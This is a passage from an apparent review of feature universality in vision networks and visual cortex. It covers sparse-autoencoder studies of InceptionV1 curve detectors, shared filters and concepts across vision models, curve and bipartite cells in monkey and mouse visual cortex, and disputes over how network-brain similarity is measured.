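Single units may be the wrong thing to compare across networks. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) points out that first-layer weights in two networks are directly comparable because both networks receive the same pixels. Second-layer units receive the outputs of first-layer units, which differ arbitrarily between networks, so second-layer weights are comparable only after aligning the two networks' activations.

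In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the curve family using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split another network's activations into directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The method applies Olshausen and Field's sparse coding to a layer's activity instead of to image patches. For the layer mixed3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many directions as there were units. Some directions matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations between theirs. A unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations split mainly into two features that each respond to one of the orientations and a leftover feature that responds to both. The leftover feature shrank as Gorton increased the pressure for sparseness.

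Gorton calls this a very early report and supports it with examples instead of a systematic count. But if the result holds up, someone comparing networks unit by unit could easily have concluded that InceptionV1 lacked a curve detector found in another network, when that detector was spread over several of InceptionV1's units.

In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found that even Gorton's features were parts of a larger feature. Their version of the autoencoder can assign a block of directions to one feature. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As an artificial curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's activity traces a closed loop, and the position on the loop gives the curve's orientation. This loop is a manifold, a continuous shape within the space of possible activations. The original neurons and Gorton's features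 each respond to one stretch of it.

The loop is more complicated than a plain circle. Fel and colleagues broke it into waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full rotation, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. The second wave has the same value for a curve and that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues propose that this is why some families of curve-detecting units repeat every 180 degrees.

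Whether two networks share a feature can depend on whether the comparison is between individual units or between the manifolds formed by their joint responses. Suppose two networks each use two units to represent a curve's orientation θ as a circle. In one network the units respond as cos θ and sin θ, and in the other as cos(θ − 45°) and sin(θ − 45°). Over all orientations, no unit in the first network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the second, but the manifolds match perfectly because a single rotation turns one pair of responses exactly into the other.

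Comparing manifolds therefore removes some false mismatches, but it also makes a match less informative. If a network distinguishes all orientations of a curve and its activity changes smoothly as the curve turns, that activity must trace a closed loop. Finding a loop in a second network would therefore show little more than that the network represents orientation. Finding the same 59/18/12 split would be more surprising, but Fel and colleagues measured that split only in InceptionV1. The problem extends beyond curves. In DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, the average block used two to four dimensions even when sixteen were available.

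### Comparisons across recent vision models

Some recent convolutional networks split each convolution into two steps. The first slides a separate small filter over each channel, which is the map of one unit's responses across the image. The second mixes the channels at each position. This separation makes the spatial filters from every layer easy to collect and compare.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, reported that these filters remain generic at every depth, and that frozen filters from a network trained on one dataset work well on another. Their follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), cites an earlier count in which more than 95% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2, and 90% of those in ConvNeXt, fell into clusters resembling differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. It then reduces the collection to eight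 filters. Networks that use only these eight, frozen from the start, still exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) found in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* that six of the eight filters look like first derivatives of a Gaussian, one like a blob and one like a sharpening filter. Replacing the learned filters with idealized formulas reduced accuracy only slightly. These formulas are closely related to the functions Lindeberg had proposed for simple cells, so something like the first-layer match extends through the whole network.

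A spatial filter is only part of a feature, because the mixing step determines what each channel represents. A derivative filter finds the edge of a furry region when applied to a channel that responds to fur, and the edge of a wheel when applied to a channel that responds to wheels. In a layer with 384 channels and 7-by-7 filters, the spatial step has 18,816 weights and a simple mixing step has 147,456, or 89% of the total. The eight filters don't constrain the mixing weights. The shift-symmetry argument may also explain why the filters recur, because a map of fur responses, like a photograph, has much the same statistics everywhere.

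In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared the features themselves in three vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them instead of sliding filters across the image. DinoV2 learned without labels, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and the third, called ViT, learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of all three, with a shared dictionary of 6,144 concepts. Each training step encodes one model's activity, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct all three models' activity from that code.

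More than 1,000 concepts fired about equally often in the three models. A second group clustered around 0.6 on an evenness score from 0 to 1. A concept that fires equally in two models and never in the third would score log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. Many concepts therefore seem to fire mainly in two of the models.

Because a concept can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches, Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often all three fired together on the same patch. This happened in about 27% of a concept's firings in DinoV2, 33% in ViT and 34% in SigLIP. For the hundred or so most important concepts, the figure was between 50% and 80%. The shared concepts included colors, curves, dog faces and the faces of animals in groups. Only DinoV2 had concepts for converging perspective lines and tilted views, which may reflect its training on different crops of the same scene.

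These results suggest a common core of features and a long tail that depends on training. The core is probably smaller than they suggest, since the training procedure favors concepts that help reconstruct the activations of all three models. To check this, the researchers looked for the same concepts in autoencoders trained on each model alone. They found reasonably close counterparts for 38% of the concepts in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with none for random directions. They interpret the remaining concepts as shared ones that single-model training misses, but joint training could have produced some of them.

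In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seed, and reported that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across models. The features found by sparse autoencoders also vary with the random seed. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same part of one model, Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features recurred. When autoencoders find few shared features in two models, some of the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

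## What recordings from animal visual cortex show

Neuroscientists have found cells in monkeys that respond to curves and, more recently, cells in mice that resemble high-low frequency detectors. The mouse result comes close to the test that Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In*. Other researchers compare brains and networks overall by scoring how well a network predicts responses in V1, but a good score doesn't mean that the two share features.

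### Curve-selective cells

Area V4 lies a few stages beyond V1 in the monkey's visual pathway. In 1999 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor reported how single V4 cells in macaques responded to isolated angles and curves. Pasupathy (2006) later wrote that the cells had strong, systematic preferences for a curve's orientation and sharpness. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) then built a large set of more complex shapes by combining convex and concave pieces of outline. A cell's response to these shapes depended on the curvature at one place on the boundary. For example, one cell might respond to shapes with a sharp bulge at the upper right, largely regardless of the rest of the outline.

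Like V4 cells, InceptionV1's curve detectors prefer particular orientations and curvatures and come after a stage of straight-edge detectors, but the match is loose. V4 cells vary in how sharp an angle they prefer, whereas InceptionV1's detectors respond more weakly to corners than to smooth curves. V4 cells are also sensitive to where a curve sits on an object, while the handmade replica of InceptionV1's detectors worked from the arc alone. Neuroscientists knew about curve cells in V4 two decades before *Zoom In*, so the network units didn't provide a new prediction about the brain.

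Monkeys may have such cells earlier in the visual pathway than V4. In 2018 Shiming Tang and colleagues imaged the upper layers of macaque V1 and reported that many cells there responded better to corners, curves and crossings than to straight edges. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) describes a convolutional network fitted to recordings from macaque V1. The network recovered Gabor-like and center-surround receptive fields, but also more abstract patterns spread over several parts of the image.

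These results complicate the usual pairing of V1 with a network's first layer. Unlike a first-layer unit, a V1 cell receives signals that the retina and thalamus have already processed, and it exchanges signals with other V1 cells. If some V1 cells detect curves, their counterparts in a network would be several layers deep.

### The two-part cells of mouse V1

Pasupathy and Connor chose their shapes because they suspected that curvature mattered. Researchers can rely less on such hypotheses when they search with a digital twin, a neural network trained to predict how recorded neurons would respond to new images. They can test millions of images on a simulated neuron, but only thousands on a living one.

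Zhiwei Ding, Dat Tran and colleagues ran such a search in mice and published it in February 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. On the first day of each experiment, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 cells. Overnight, they trained several small convolutional networks on the recordings to predict the cells' responses. For images left out of training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after a correction for noise, across 33,714 cells in 14 mice.

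The researchers then used the twin to synthesize the image that should excite each cell most, along with 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum response in the model. The cell requires the features that stay constant across these 20 images and tolerates changes in the others. The procedure worked on simulated cells with known properties, producing nearly identical Gabor patches for simple cells and Gabor patches with different phases for complex cells.

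On the second day, the researchers showed the mice the synthetic images while recording from the same cells. In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. As a control, Ding and colleagues altered the best image in random directions but kept it closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were. These control images produced only 55% of the response to the varied images. The cells therefore tolerate specific changes rather than any small change.

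A few cells behaved like classical complex cells, and some gave nearly identical images, like simple cells. Many others had a receptive field with two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one that responded to almost any crop of a particular texture. The researchers tested this description by building new images from it. Images with the fixed pattern in one part and the texture in the other produced 86% of the cells' response to the original varied images, compared with 31% when crops of the texture filled the whole receptive field. Both parts contribute, but the texture part contributes more. Blanking the texture part of the best image reduced the response to 33%, while blanking the fixed part reduced it to 74%.

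For most of these tests, the researchers picked cells whose images varied a lot, but a random sample of well-predicted cells gave similar results. Eye movements didn't explain the two-part structure, and recordings with electrodes instead of a microscope gave similar measurements.

The two parts usually also differed in spatial frequency. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, and in about 5% it preferred coarser detail. This suggested that the cells help find object boundaries. To test the idea in the twin, the researchers took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced each bird and its background with gratings. For 99.1% of the modeled V1 cells, the most exciting image contained a boundary between two gratings. By contrast, 83.3% of idealized simple cells and 75% of idealized complex cells preferred a single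 grating.

The 99.1% figure is limited evidence because it comes entirely from simulation and counts only which image ranked first. A cell that responded 1% more to a boundary than to a plain grating would count the same as one that did not respond to plain gratings at all. The boundaries were also not all of the high-low kind. The two gratings differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

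### The match with high-low frequency detectors

Ding and colleagues note a close parallel between these cells and high-low frequency detectors. *Zoom In* had called for features to be found first in a network and then in an animal, and this case fits that order because the network units were public by 2020. Neuroscientists had also singled out these units as a candidate for such a match, which partly answers the worry that one of hundreds of network features was bound to resemble something in a mouse. The team wasn't looking for high-low frequency detectors, so wishful searching can't explain the result.

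But the experiment wasn't designed to test the prediction, so nobody specified beforehand what would count as a match. The network units are a small family, fifteen in one layer of InceptionV1, whereas some degree of two-part structure seems to be common in mouse V1. Researchers also haven't shown that the network units tolerate shifts of texture as the mouse cells do.

The universality hypothesis also covers circuits, for which the evidence is even thinner. Researchers have worked out how InceptionV1 builds its detectors, but not how the mouse builds its two-part cells. Ding and colleagues used a dataset that combines recordings with an electron-microscope map of the connections between cells. They measured how varied each cell's images were, on a scale where an idealized simple cell scores 0 and an idealized complex cell scores 1. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving cell scored on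 average 0.16 higher than the sending cell, compared with 0.14 for nearby pairs without a connection. The small difference between connected and unconnected pairs fits the idea that cells build tolerance in stages, but it doesn't show which inputs supply the fine and coarse parts of a receptive field.

Another objection is that the images came from a convolutional model. If such models tend to detect high-low boundaries, features found in a twin might come from the model rather than the mouse. In the Bernstein Network's press release *How mice see* (2026), team member Alexander Ecker replied that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The evidence supports him on the images, which excited cells in living animals and stayed much the same when the team changed the model's architecture, its random starting weights or the method of synthesis. His reply doesn't cover the boundary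 preferences, which the team measured only in the twin.

The mouse study therefore only partly meets the test in *Zoom In*. Mice have cells that respond where fine detail meets coarse, and researchers had already described units of that kind in networks. It is still unknown whether the cells and units compute the same thing. A useful experiment, which wouldn't need animals, would be to synthesize varied images for InceptionV1's detectors and check whether the detectors, like the mouse cells, have a fixed part and a shift-tolerant part.

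### The search in primates

Ding and colleagues leave the comparison with primates to future work and warn that V1 is organized differently in primates in some respects. In the closest existing study, *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) took a different approach, using digital twins of 438 cells in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins, picked the 15 that excited each cell most and the 15 that excited it least, and had a language model describe what each set had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions.

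In both V1 and V4, the new pictures drove more than 96% of the modeled cells above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs. Random photographs did so for about 10% of them. The descriptions of V1 cells were mostly about oriented edges and spatial frequency, while those of V4 cells combined form, color and texture.

Nothing like the two-part mouse cell stands out in these descriptions, but the method could easily miss one. It summarizes the photographs that excite a cell most in a sentence or so, and "fine stripes" might describe a cell that responds strongly only to fine stripes next to a smooth patch. Lad and colleagues also checked their descriptions only in the twins, not in monkeys. These twins start from networks already trained to classify photographs, so they are a poor source of independent evidence that brains and networks share features.

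### Predicting the responses of macaque V1

Many comparisons between networks and brains measure how well one system predicts the other, without comparing individual features. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, did this with recordings from 102 macaque V1 neurons. The monkeys had seen 450 images of synthetic textures and of noise with the same power at each frequency as the textures. For each candidate network, the researchers condensed each layer's activity into 25 combined signals and fitted a weighted sum of these to each neuron's firing rate. They then correlated the predictions with the neuron's responses to images left out of the fit. A network's score is the median correlation across neurons for its best layer.

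The best predictor of V1 was a bank of filters that engineers had designed by hand in the 1990s, with four orientations and five scales, followed by the standard formulas for simple and complex cells. It substantially outperformed every learned model. AlexNet trained to classify photographs predicted V1 only modestly better than AlexNet with random weights. Training the network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image helped more, as did the researchers' own method, which trained each stage separately on simulated video without labels.

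This supports the old description of V1 as a bank of oriented filters, but it is some evidence against the claim that image classifiers learn the same filters as V1. It is also consistent with Ringach's finding that learned filters have a different mix of shapes from macaque cells. However, the test used textures and noise, which contain few object boundaries, so it would hardly have revealed a preference like that of the mouse cells.

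### Why an untrained network can predict V1

A network with random weights can predict V1 responses reasonably well even though it has no edge detectors, because the regression used for the fit may combine many units into an edge detector that no single unit contains. A grayscale filter on an 11-by-11 grid has 121 weights, so a weighted sum of 121 random filters of that size can almost certainly reproduce any other filter on the grid, including a perfect Gabor function. Setting negative outputs to zero complicates the sum, but a regression can still build an edge detector if the network has enough units.

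Yerxa and colleagues tested for this by limiting the number of units the fit could use, from about 1,000 down to five. With few units, the trained networks outperformed the random one by a wider margin. In V1, the random network came close to the classifier only when the fit could use hundreds of units for each neuron. Training therefore seems to concentrate information useful for predicting V1 in individual units, and the usual score hides much of this effect. However, even predicting a neuron from five units does not show that any one of them has the same receptive field as the neuron.

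Other researchers regard the success of untrained networks as a finding about brains. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that untrained convolutional networks predict visual cortex in monkeys and people well if they pool over space and have very many channels. Other architectures gained much less from extra width. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) took this as a sign that a network's structure alone helps to explain its resemblance to the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes random-weight networks that beat pretrained classifiers. However, an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for similarity to the brain, so brain data still shaped these networks.

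If structure explains much of the resemblance, that would count against the usual explanation for universality, that different systems converge because they learn from the same world. Comparing the results with those of an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone.

### A dispute about normalization

The claim that untrained networks can match V1 better than trained ones depends partly on how researchers process the data. Leutenegger reported such a result for the small networks described earlier, using brain scans of three people who looked at 720 photographs. For every pair of photographs, he measured how different the two responses were in the brain and in the network, then checked whether the two sets of differences ranked the pairs in a similar order. This method, called representational similarity analysis, doesn't fit the network to the brain.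 The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022.

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced the untrained networks' advantage to a processing choice. He focused on a pattern of activity common to all the images, which arises because some voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) give higher readings than others for every image. Suppose two images produce opposite responses in three voxels, (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), with a correlation of −1. Adding the common pattern (6, 0, −6) to both gives (7, −2, −5) and (5, 2, −7), and the correlation rises to 0.85.

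With the common pattern left in, the measured differences mostly reflect how strongly each image activates V1 overall. This was also true of the untrained network, more so than of the trained one, which gave the untrained network its advantage. When Leutenegger removed the common pattern, the gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.005. He also predicted that leaving the pattern in would create the advantage in a second dataset, and it did in all eight participants. With that dataset's standard processing, none of 28 ways of running the analysis favored the untrained network. It remains unexplained why the untrained network was still ahead in the first dataset under a different measure of distance, which the common pattern can't affect.

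Regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the common pattern. Under regression, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. In the second, with each feature map averaged to a 4-by-4 grid, the median correlation was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. But a baseline that recorded only brightness and local contrast reached 0.417 with 32 numbers per image, compared with 512 for the networks. This baseline scored higher than every network in the regression tests in both datasets.

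In the first dataset, Leutenegger also tried a bank of Gabor filters, which scored no higher than 0.021, compared with 0.081 to 0.111 for the brightness and contrast baseline. The filters probably scored poorly because each voxel averages over many cells with different preferred orientations, so much of their selectivity cancels and overall contrast remains. Decades of single-cell recordings rule out the alternative explanation that V1 has little to do with oriented edges. Yerxa and colleagues, who worked with single neurons, found oriented filters far ahead. The two studies also differ in species, images and filter bank design, but they show how easily the ranking of models can change with the measurement.
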